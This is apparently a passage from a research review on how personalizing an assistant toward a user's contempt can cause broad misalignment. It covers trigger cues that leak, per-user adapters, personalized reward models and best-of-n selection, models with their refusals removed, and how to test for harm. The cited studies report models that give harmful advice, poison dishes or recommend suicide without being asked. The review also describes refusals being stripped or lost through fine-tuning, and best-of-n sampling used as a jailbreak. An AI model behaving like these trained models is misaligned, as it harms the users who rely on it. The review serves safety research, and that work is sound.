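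In all these experiments, the cue brings out broad misalignment. The recipe model learned to poison fish dishes, but it also gave a misaligned answer to a question about boredom on a fishing trip. These models therefore fail the second condition for separation as well as the first.

### Which prompts bring the trait back

Developers could contain a leaky trigger more easily if they could predict which prompts set it off. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested two predictors on open Qwen models tuned on bad advice. The first was how similar a prompt's text is to the training instruction. The second was how similar the model's activations just before it answers are to its average activations on the training examples.

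The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. Other prompts fell in between, and activations predicted their effect better than wording did. The rank correlations were 0.89 for activations and 0.67 for wording in the smaller model, and 0.77 and 0.51 in the larger one. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, similarity of wording did not help predict the effect, but activations still did, with correlations of 0.90 or more.

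This helps explain the earlier surprising results. A prompt about secure code can put a model in nearly the same internal state as one about insecure code, although a person would read them as opposites. Kwon and colleagues report only correlations, so they don't show that this similarity causes the trait to return. But a developer who rules out prompts that sound harmless will probably miss some that can bring the trait back.

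### Clean data can strengthen the cue

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good examples to the training data can increase misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on small tasks, with an inoculation instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, only slightly more than the untuned model's 4.3%. When clean answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt, made up most of the training data, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation instruction and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

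In another experiment, the researchers used a user's name as the cue. They trained the same model to give outdated bird names to a user called Michael. Training on outdated bird names can make a model write like someone from the nineteenth century, and this model did so in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added training examples that gave current bird names to James and Alice, the figure was 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

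Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples work by contrast. If every question about birds comes from Michael, the training data doesn't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with birds. Once other users ask about birds and get modern answers, only the name can explain the difference. This fits their finding that clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the other examples. In the cheating experiment, mathematics problems had no such effect.

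The clean data strengthened the trait when the cue was present and hardly changed the model without it, which a developer who wants a persona tied to a cue might see as progress. But the cue brought out broader misalignment than the cheating on minor tasks in the training examples. A company could also create such a contrast by accident. If it trains one model on conversations with many users, the ordinary users' chats could teach the model to associate contempt with one name or turn of phrase. These results come from small models, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown.

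Other methods limit more tightly when the trait appears. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, inoculated only the examples that might show the unwanted trait and paired a small set of clean ones with varied ordinary prompts. In all six settings, the trait appeared less in ordinary conversation than with standard inoculation. They also trained models to show the trait only when the instruction came with a password. The models showed it much less with wrong or altered passwords than with the correct one.

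*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a new token that the model learns during training. With the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, a user could bring back misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers by typing the trait's ordinary name, compared with at most 8% with the learned token.

However, a new token doesn't guarantee that bad behavior stays in its intended context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to teach a large model that bad behavior belongs to a context marked by a token. After they trained it on risky advice in that context, the misalignment rate outside it was 17%, compared with 41% without the preparation. But the model still showed misalignment without the token when prompts resembled the training prompts, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall.

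### When the cue is the user's ordinary way of talking

On this evidence, a fine-tuned model's hateful persona is tied to a trigger but sometimes appears without it. Good training can keep this leakage small. No experiment has shown that the model stays careful and honest on other subjects while the trigger is active, which is the condition that protects the user. The experiments also didn't train a model on contempt that its user had asked for. Such a model might be contemptuous of others and still loyal to its user, but the developer would have to show that.

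If a password or a special mode controls the contempt, the user can switch it on to complain about the neighbors and off before asking about a contract. But a user who wants an assistant that always shares their outlook will leave it on. A model trained on that user's past conversations may show contempt without a switch, because it can learn to respond that way to the user's name, favorite phrases and usual complaints.

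Mai and Kaczér (2026) show in *ContextLift* that a model needs little of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice in one field at a time, mixed with ordinary safe answers. They then opened each standard test question with one sentence in which the user described a situation from that field without asking for anything. In a second version, they copied sentences of this kind from the training prompts into some of the safe examples without changing the answers.

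| Field of the bad advice | No cue, ordinary safe data | Cue, ordinary safe data | Cue, safe data with copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Law | 2.9% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medicine | 5.6% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

If the cue is the user's ordinary way of talking, the headache question contains it too. A tester who writes in a neutral style would see the figures in the first column, but the user who commissioned the assistant would get results closer to those in the second, and so would be the person the boundary protects least.

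The last column suggests that it is better to train the model to respond to what the user is asking for and largely ignore who seems to be asking. The model learned from the safe examples that a person's situation doesn't determine how it should answer, and it still gave bad advice on more than 90% of the requests it had been trained to answer badly. For the contemptuous user, the training data would need many ordinary questions in the user's own voice, complaints included, with careful answers. The remaining failures in the experiment came mostly from sentences that implied a request for advice in the field of the bad training data. The nearest equivalent here would be a question that mixes the two subjects, such as what to take for a headache after a night of noise from the shelter next door.

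## Per-user adapters and personalized reward models

A company that serves many people also has to keep one user's contempt from affecting other users' assistants. It usually leaves the shared model unchanged and stores what the system learns about each user separately, in an adapter or in a reward model that ranks answers. Both methods can protect other users, but an adapter does much less to protect the user who asked for the contempt.

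### How an adapter works

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. An adapter leaves such a matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 × 4 and *A* is 4 × 4,096, together they have 32,768 weights, about 0.2% as many. The shared dimension, here 4, is the adapter's rank. Training changes only *A* and *B*, and each user gets a different pair.

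### Keeping one user's values from the others

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system that combines a frozen model with four shared adapters for subjects such as programming and security. Each user also has a private folder of 2 to 5 megabytes, which holds a rank-4 adapter, steering vectors and a record of which subjects the user favors. Everything shared stays frozen while the private adapter trains, so nothing about the user enters the shared weights. The company removes a user's influence by deleting the folder.

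Schneider and colleagues tested this on two small models with four invented users. They measured contamination, meaning similarity between different users' answers beyond what the shared model would explain. It was 0.009 in one model and 0.049 in the other, compared with overall similarities of 0.27 and 0.35. When they left out a user's folder, the answers matched those of the unpersonalized system, within a margin for random variation, in 82% and 89% of checks. They attribute the mismatches to chance.

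The four users had different interests, which made separation easy to demonstrate. But the main argument doesn't depend on the test, because an adapter that isn't loaded can't affect an answer. Separation could still fail if a thief loaded a stolen folder into another copy of the same open model. It could also fail if the shared adapters were updated from users' conversations, which the researchers suggest doing with added noise to protect privacy. The noise limits what the system learns from any one person, but it wouldn't keep out an attitude that many users share.

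Other systems save space by sharing some parameters between users. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* that private adapters have a lot in common. 32 directions from one group's adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. Their method therefore learns a bank of small shared updates from one group of users. A new user's history determines which updates the system considers, and each question adjusts the mixture. The system then trains only eight numbers for that user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they tested against, and it predicted users' preferences better on all 12 measures.

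A new user can't alter the shared bank, which protects everyone else from that user. But the bank is built from earlier users' data, and if many of them were contemptuous, one of the shared updates might make the model contemptuous too. The system might then apply that update to a newcomer with a similar history who never asked for it. Sui and colleagues tested accuracy but did not test for this risk.

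### Spread within one user's conversations

Once the company loads a user's adapter, *BA* acts on every input, including the question about a headache. This is easiest to see at rank 1, where *A* is a single row *a* and *B* is a single column *b*. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes:

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + (*a* · *x*) *b*

The adapter always pushes the output in the same direction, *b*, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches *a*. It works like a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. If the headache question partly matches *a*, its answer gets some of the same push as the answer to the complaint.

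A small adapter can still change a model's general character, so its size doesn't make it safe. According to *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The paper then did the same in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice, and misaligned answers to the eight standard questions rose sharply soon after training began. The paper multiplied the adapter's effect by a large scaling factor, so the adapter could have a strong effect despite having few weights.

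A smaller adapter may even cause more misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on the original insecure code, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a specialized way of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a malicious character that the model already represents.

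That evidence is limited because this series has only one adapter per rank. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The rank-64 adapters also fit the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause.

Changing more of the model doesn't reliably prevent misalignment either. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misalignment, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22%. Contempt for the poor is probably more like the medical advice, because its harmful content is stated openly in ordinary prose.

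Schneider and colleagues' private adapters have rank 4, well within the range where misalignment has appeared, but their experiments didn't test for it. Sui and colleagues' method might offer some protection, because it chooses a new mixture of shared updates for each question. In principle, it could use a contemptuous update for a question about the shelter and leave it out for one about a contract. But it chooses updates to predict what the user wants, and the user's eight numbers apply to every question. It is an open question whether this would keep the contempt from spreading to other topics, so a developer would have to test each user's assistant.

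### Scoring answers for one user

A personalized reward model stores the user's values outside the model that writes the answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, calculate the score that user *u* would give to answer *y* to question *x* as a weighted sum:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵤ · *φ*(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵤ,₁ *φ*₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵤ,d *φ*d(*x*, *y*)

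The features *φ* describe the answer and are the same for everyone, while the weights *w*ᵤ are specific to each user. As an invented example, suppose the features are clarity, warmth and scorn for poor people. A kind answer about the shelter scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0 on them, and a contemptuous one scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. An ordinary user with weights of 1, 1 and −1 would give the kind answer 1.7 and the contemptuous one −0.1. The user who despises the poor, with weights of 1, 0 and 1, would give them 0.8 and 1.5. In practice, the system learns the features from many people's choices, and they aren't labeled like this.

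To add a new user, the company freezes the features and asks the user to choose between pairs of answers. It then fits the weights so the chosen answers tend to score higher. Under the model, the chance that the user prefers *y* to *y*′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵤ(*y*) − *r*ᵤ(*y*′))). With the scores above, the contemptuous user would choose the contemptuous answer about 67% of the time.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on invented users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. Given ten choices from a new user, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance.

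*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar weighted sum, with starting weights trained to adapt quickly to any user from a few of that user's choices. The training emphasizes users whose preferences are hard to learn. This is meant to serve people with unusual tastes, but it could equally help the system learn an unusual hatred.

### Re-ranking answers from an unchanged model

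Picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers from the original model is called best-of-*n*. The alternative is to train the model against the scores.

Training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average *r*ᵤ − *β* × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each of the new model's answers has become, then average over those answers. The result is in nats. A small *β* lets training move the model far from the original. Because training changes the weights, it can also affect answers to questions on which nobody checked the scores.

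Best-of-*n* has a fixed limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that:

KL(best-of-*n* ‖ original model) ≤ ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, ln 16 is about 2.77 and 15/16 is about 0.94, so the divergence is at most about 1.8 nats. The true value can be much lower, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many answers the company samples.

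Best-of-*n* can only return an answer that the original model wrote, which gives a related limit that is more useful for judging safety. If the original model gives a certain kind of answer with probability *p*, the user sees that kind with probability at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the *n* answers is of that kind.

Re-ranking answers with a personalized reward model can make a fairly common attitude dominant while keeping very rare behavior rare. Suppose the reward model chooses among 16 answers. If the original model sneers at the homeless in 5% of its answers about the shelter, re-ranking could raise that to as much as 56%. If the original model recommends a dangerous dose for a headache once in 10,000 answers, the user would see such advice at most 0.16% of the time, even if the reward model always preferred it. An adapter has no such limit, because it can raise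 the probability of answers that the original model would almost never have written.

This limit follows from the mathematics, whatever the user's weights are. The claim that a re-ranked assistant would be safe in practice rests only on its design. Barreto and colleagues re-ranked up to 40 answers and found that the personalized choice suited the invented users better than a generic reward model's choice, but didn't look for misalignment.

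### Where the safeguard fails

The unchanged model is a safeguard only if it rarely gives harmful answers. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-*n* as an effective jailbreak, by sampling until a harmful answer appears. The safeguard also limits the contempt that the user wants. If a well-trained assistant gives one contemptuous answer in 1,000, best-of-16 would produce one at most 1.6% of the time, and the user would complain. The company might then add a prompt that asks for scorn. The limit would still hold, but relative to the prompted model, which may already give more harmful answers on other subjects.

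The company might also raise *n*, which would make errors in the reward model matter more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-*n* suffers from reward hacking when *n* is large. As *n* grows, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant of best-of-*n* that penalizes answers the original model was unlikely to give, and they prove that its performance doesn't decline as *n* grows. Performance here means giving people what they really prefer. For the contemptuous user, the correction would make the assistant's contempt match the user's preferences more closely, which wouldn't necessarily make the assistant safer.

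There is little reason to use a large *n* anyway. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of *n* answers can beat a single answer from the original model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Going from 16 answers to 100 raises that maximum from 94% to 99%, but doubles the limit on divergence from 1.8 to 3.6 nats.

These limits apply to each answer separately, so the total divergence over ten answers could reach about 18 nats. Each contemptuous answer the system selects also stays in the chat history, and Liu and colleagues found that this can lead some models to give more harmful answers if the user asks for more of the same.

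Finally, a company may later train the model on the answers that re-ranking selected, because generating 16 answers for every question is expensive. Meta did this with best-of-*n* answers when it trained Llama 2. Training on the answers selected for the contemptuous user would put the contempt into the model's weights, which re-ranking alone leaves unchanged.

### Rewriting the answer

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate a model's values from its knowledge. A frozen model writes an answer, and a second model rewrites it to fit the user's values. Before the rewrite, the system estimates how strongly the answer expresses each of Schwartz's ten values. It then converts an instruction, such as a request to emphasize tradition, into changes to those ten numbers and adds them to the estimates to get a target. They trained the second model with a reward that adds a score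 for matching the target to a score for keeping the same facts.

| Rewriter | Same facts (0 to 1) | Match with target values (up to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, after VISA training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The trained rewriter preserved the facts best, though only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt. Gemini matched the target values more closely but changed much more of the content.

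In another experiment, the researchers used the rewriter to prepare mathematics training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics had shifted the models' values, and the rewritten data reduced that shift by 35% in a very small model and 43% in a larger one, with similar test scores. The researchers have thus tested whether the rewriter preserves facts and whether it can reduce unintended shifts in ordinary values, but not whether a rewriter aimed at an objectionable value would mislead or harm the user.

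The design offers some protection against a dishonest contract summary, because a rewriter that leaves out the costly clause would score lower on consistency during training. But that score doesn't specifically penalize cruelty, and the rewriter handles every answer, including the one about the headache. The rewriter is also a trained model, so training it on contempt could make it misaligned too. The original answer still exists, though, so a developer could automatically compare the two versions and show the original whenever the rewritten one changes a dose or drops a clause.

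### Limits that no preference can override

Some researchers want to put certain behavior beyond the reach of personalization. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls this bounded personalization and sorts behavior into three groups:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalize freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
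| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

The main test is whether a behavior affects only the user or also other people, although accuracy and safety stay fixed either way. The headache dose and the contract summary clearly belong in the last row. Contempt is harder to place because it is partly a matter of tone, concerns a value-laden topic, and may harm third parties. A threatening letter to a tenant plainly harms a third party, but the framework doesn't settle whether a sneer seen only by its intended reader does.

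A developer also has to turn such limits into rules the system can apply. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards, such as safety and factuality, to the reward model. If *s* is a safety score and *c* is a weight that no user can change, the total becomes *r*ᵤ + *c* × *s*. This lowers the score of unsafe answers but doesn't rule them out. With *c* = 2, an answer that is 0.5 less safe than another loses 1 point, but the system will still choose it if the user's own weights give it 1.5 more points for its scorn.

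A system with a real limit would reject every answer below a minimum safety score and use the user's weights to rank only the rest. This is easy to add to best-of-*n*, because the system has complete answers before the user sees any. A developer could check an adapter's answers the same way.

These proposals are design arguments. Gârbacea's paper reports no experiments, and Barreto and colleagues didn't test any safety features. The protection would depend on which harms the safety score detects. If it detects only violence and dangerous medical advice, it will pass a polite contract summary that leaves out a clause that costs the user money.

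## Starting from a model with its refusals removed

Some developers publish their models' weights, and other people can alter those models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) calls these "uncensored" models popular but doesn't say who uses them. A user who despises the poor can turn to one of them instead of waiting for a company to tune an assistant. The model will probably write contempt on request, so the user may need only a prompt.

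The usual claim is that a model with its refusals removed differs from the original only in what it refuses. If so, it would help a landlord harass a tenant but would still recommend the right dose of painkiller for a headache. But if removing refusals also makes a model misaligned, the user would start from a model that is already unsafe.

### Harm on request and harm nobody asked for

A compliant model does harm when someone asks for it, while a misaligned model also does harm when nobody asks. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure separately how often the model fulfills harmful requests and how often it gives harmful answers to innocent prompts. *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, a blog post by yongzx, points out that research on jailbreaking uses harmful requests, while research on emergent misalignment mostly uses innocent prompts, such as a user saying they feel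 bored.

Some studies don't separate compliance from misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that making Mistral-7B stop refusing requests in the area of safety also made it refuse less in other areas, such as bias and cybersecurity. The paper calls this emergent misalignment, but it measured refusals, so the result shows only that compliance spread.

Researchers also need to choose innocent prompts carefully. OpenAI's 44 test questions include one from a user who wants to go scuba diving without any training. A model that has learned to say yes to everything might approve the dive without malice. The most informative prompts are ones where a harmful answer defeats the user's purpose, such as a request to summarize a contract.

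### The jailbroken control

To test whether training on insecure code had simply jailbroken GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues trained a comparison model to accept harmful requests. According to yongzx, 98% of its training examples were harmless, and in the other 2% the assistant complied with a harmful request.

The insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests but was broadly misaligned. The jailbroken model mostly complied with harmful requests, but Evans reports basically no misalignment from it on the eight open questions.

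However, a critic has pointed out that the gap almost disappears on the 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance, where the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time and the jailbroken model 5.2%. The jailbroken model may have become slightly misaligned, or this longer list may contain more questions that an overly obliging model answers badly. Either way, the control shows that compliance and misalignment can occur separately, but not that a jailbroken model is harmless on innocent prompts.

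Evans reports that base models, which have had no training as assistants and so never learned to refuse, also became misaligned after training on insecure code. When he and his colleagues tested both kinds of model with prompts formatted like the training data, the base models were more misaligned than the assistants. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on breaking a habit of refusal.

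### OpenAI's helpful-only models

OpenAI has trained versions of its models to answer every request. It calls these versions helpful-only and uses them for internal evaluations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues tested the helpful-only GPT-4o before training it on any bad advice. Its misalignment score was already 7%. In about half of the misaligned answers, a user had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and explained how to do it. Most of the others were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had requested.

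This behavior is the clearest evidence against the claim that a model without refusals is only compliant. The researchers had not known about it, and they think it probably spread from the helpful-only training, which included answering requests for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm. The fault was severe, but it appeared in only a few areas. The model answered the other test questions normally and did not show the general hostility of the models trained on bad advice.

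Fine-tuning on bad advice made the helpful-only model about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers written by people raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, but the bad answers were still mostly of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning on good advice written by a model left the score about the same or lowered it. The researchers don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react this way. If they do, a developer who personalizes a helpful-only model with a user's harmless messages could make a rare fault more common.

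The training method also matters. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning can reward only behavior the model already produces, so safety training acts as a buffer by making harmful answers rare. In one of the paper's training environments, two base models learned much more harmful behavior than finished assistants of the same size, but the effect of safety training depended on how the environment was designed. A company that trains a contemptuous assistant on a user's ratings would lose this buffer if it started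 from a model with its refusals removed.

### Optimism, confidence and moral judgment

People who download a model with its refusals removed usually get a finished assistant that someone has altered, and the alteration may have different side effects from helpful-only training. Fafuła had two such models bet on whether stocks would rise or fall over the coming week, given a fixed set of analysts' reports. Each model made 5,400 decisions, betting five times on each of 60 Warsaw stocks in each of 18 weeks. The two original models were given the same bets and never refused, so a loss of refusals can't directly explain any difference.

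| Change after removing refusals | Gemma 4 (26B) | Qwen3 (30B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the stock will rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own bet | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both altered models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words that express doubt. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the altered Gemma and rose in the other altered model. None of the models could predict the market. The altered Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as one would expect from a model that just predicts a rise more often.

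These are changes in disposition and don't amount to malice. An assistant that is too optimistic about stocks could cost its user money, but by mistake. The study covers only one task and one altered version of each model, both from the same maker, so the size of the changes may not carry over to other models. It does show that removing refusals also changes other behavior, and that the direction of some of those changes is hard to predict.

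Other tests also showed side effects on ordinary tasks. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that removing refusals changed scores on several ability tests by at most one point but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 7.1 points. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. However, in summaries of criminal cases, the researchers found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offense that the altered model kept, so removing refusals may make summaries of some documents more honest.

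Removing a model's refusals can leave its moral judgment largely intact. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the internal signals behind refusals with those behind judgments of right and wrong in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. In OLMo-3, a small open model, refusals depended mostly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, and removing them barely changed the model's moral judgment score (0.73 against 0.75). This may not hold for every model, since refusals in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to draw on broader moral content.

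### Refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning

A model can also lose its refusals by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on harmless instructions and answers, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
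| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Adapters protected the models at first, but Llama had lost much of that protection after 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so gentler training might do less damage to refusals as well.

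A larger study suggests that the models still recognize harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions rarely did.

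Fine-tuning weakened the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. For each original model, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last step before the model begins its answer, the activations for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and the shift was largest in the versions that complied most.

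Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. After training on 100 harmless examples had weakened refusals, training on ten examples of refusals was enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero. In one version of Llama, starting each answer with an apology cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% with no further training. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have had that information.

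Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation of why harmless training does this. They assume that a behavior such as refusal depends on a few directions in the space of weights, along which even small changes do a lot of damage. Training on an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to those directions, but its path curves toward them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time *t*, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

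damage ≥ constant × (*t*²)² = constant × *t*⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply this minimum damage by 16. The result applies only early in training and assumes the original model behaves ideally. In the runs Cao and colleagues followed, compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training, so any such acceleration probably ended early.

Losing refusals in this way is a different failure from acquiring a hateful character. Nothing in the training data leads the model to write as someone hostile, and the damage appears when a user asks for something harmful. Neither Guo's team nor Cao's tested the models on innocent prompts, but in the original GPT-4o experiments, models trained on secure code and good advice stayed aligned. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on a user's contempt could cause both failures at once. Comparing the assistant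 with a copy trained on polite conversations would help to separate them.

### Separate mechanisms for refusing and for doing harm

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* gives some evidence against the idea that refusal holds back a general malice, which would be released if refusal were removed. The researchers looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful answers, even when they had also disabled the model's refusals. The models kept most of their other abilities, although they followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless requests.

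Different kinds of harmful answers share much of this mechanism. When the researchers removed weights they had chosen using only requests for malicious software, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. But the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Refusal and the ability to write harmful answers could each be disabled without disabling the other, so removing refusals gives users access to an ability the model already had.

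Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the emergent misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers did reduce it by removing a different set of weights, which they had chosen using models already fine-tuned on such advice. So the spread of misalignment can't be explained just by a stronger general ability to write harmful text. The method finds weights that a behavior needs, not the whole mechanism. The main experiments covered models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may be organized differently.

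### Whether refusal-stripped models are only compliant

The claim that a model with its refusals removed is "only compliant" is roughly right about general malice, but too strong overall. The jailbroken control gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, and models that had lost their refusals could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But altered models also became more optimistic, one did worse on a test of truthfulness, and the helpful-only GPT-4o recommended suicide to people who had asked for ordinary advice.

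How a model lost its refusals may explain part of the difference. According to the persona explanation, training a model to supply cruel insults makes other cruel behavior more likely because it gives the model examples of a cruel speaker. Removing refusals without such examples would be less likely to change the model's character. If so, many of the altered models people download would be safer on innocent prompts than the helpful-only GPT-4o was, but this reasoning is untested.

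None of these studies gave the standard misalignment questions to both publicly available models with their refusals removed and the original models. Fafuła's matched pairs would be a good starting point. The test should include contract summaries, medical questions, and messages from users describing personal problems, because the helpful-only GPT-4o failed on messages of that last kind. Researchers should then use a prompt, and separately an adapter, to give both models in each pair the same contempt for the poor, and repeat the questions each time.

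The prompted versions are worth testing even if the altered models look safe at first. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, several open models didn't become misaligned after reading bad example answers, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. A model with its refusals removed can't avoid misalignment by refusing, so a prompt full of scornful examples might affect it more than it would affect the original model.

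## Testing a personalized model for broad misalignment

Suppose a developer has tuned an assistant for a user who despises the poor. To test whether the tuning also made the assistant behave worse on tasks unrelated to poor people, the developer picks models for comparison, checks that the tuning worked, chooses questions, grades the answers and calculates how much misalignment the results rule out. A mistake at any step can make a harmful model look safe, or the reverse.

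### Models for comparison

A tuned model's misalignment rate is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may have behaved badly before tuning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, gave eight open models a deception test before fine-tuning them, and 40% to 70% of the answers were deceptive. The developer therefore needs at least three baselines.

| Baseline | What it accounts for | How it can mislead |
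|---|---|---|
| The original model | Bad behavior that existed before tuning | Blames the value for every effect of fine-tuning |
| A copy tuned on neutral data of the same form | Effects of fine-tuning in general | May change less than a copy tuned toward any strong trait |
| The original model with the user's values in a prompt | Effects of the value without a change in the weights | May be less contemptuous than the tuned model |

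The best neutral data keeps the user's messages and replaces only the answers. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets. On their scale, where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the harmful data moved the models by 0.233 on average and the matched harmless data by −0.023. The thirteenth control, secure code, used different prompts from the insecure-code dataset and moved one model by 0.275, so a poorly matched control can have a large effect of its own. For the contemptuous user, the neutral copy should be trained on the same complaints about the homeless shelter, with civil answers of similar length.

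Even a well-matched neutral copy may not capture everything that fine-tuning does. Hunter and colleagues measured its effects in two ways. They trained copies of three models on data designed to bring out no particular trait, and they calculated each model's drift, the average change in a trait when they trained the model for other traits. The table shows three of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B, in the researchers' units.

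| Trait | After neutral training | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

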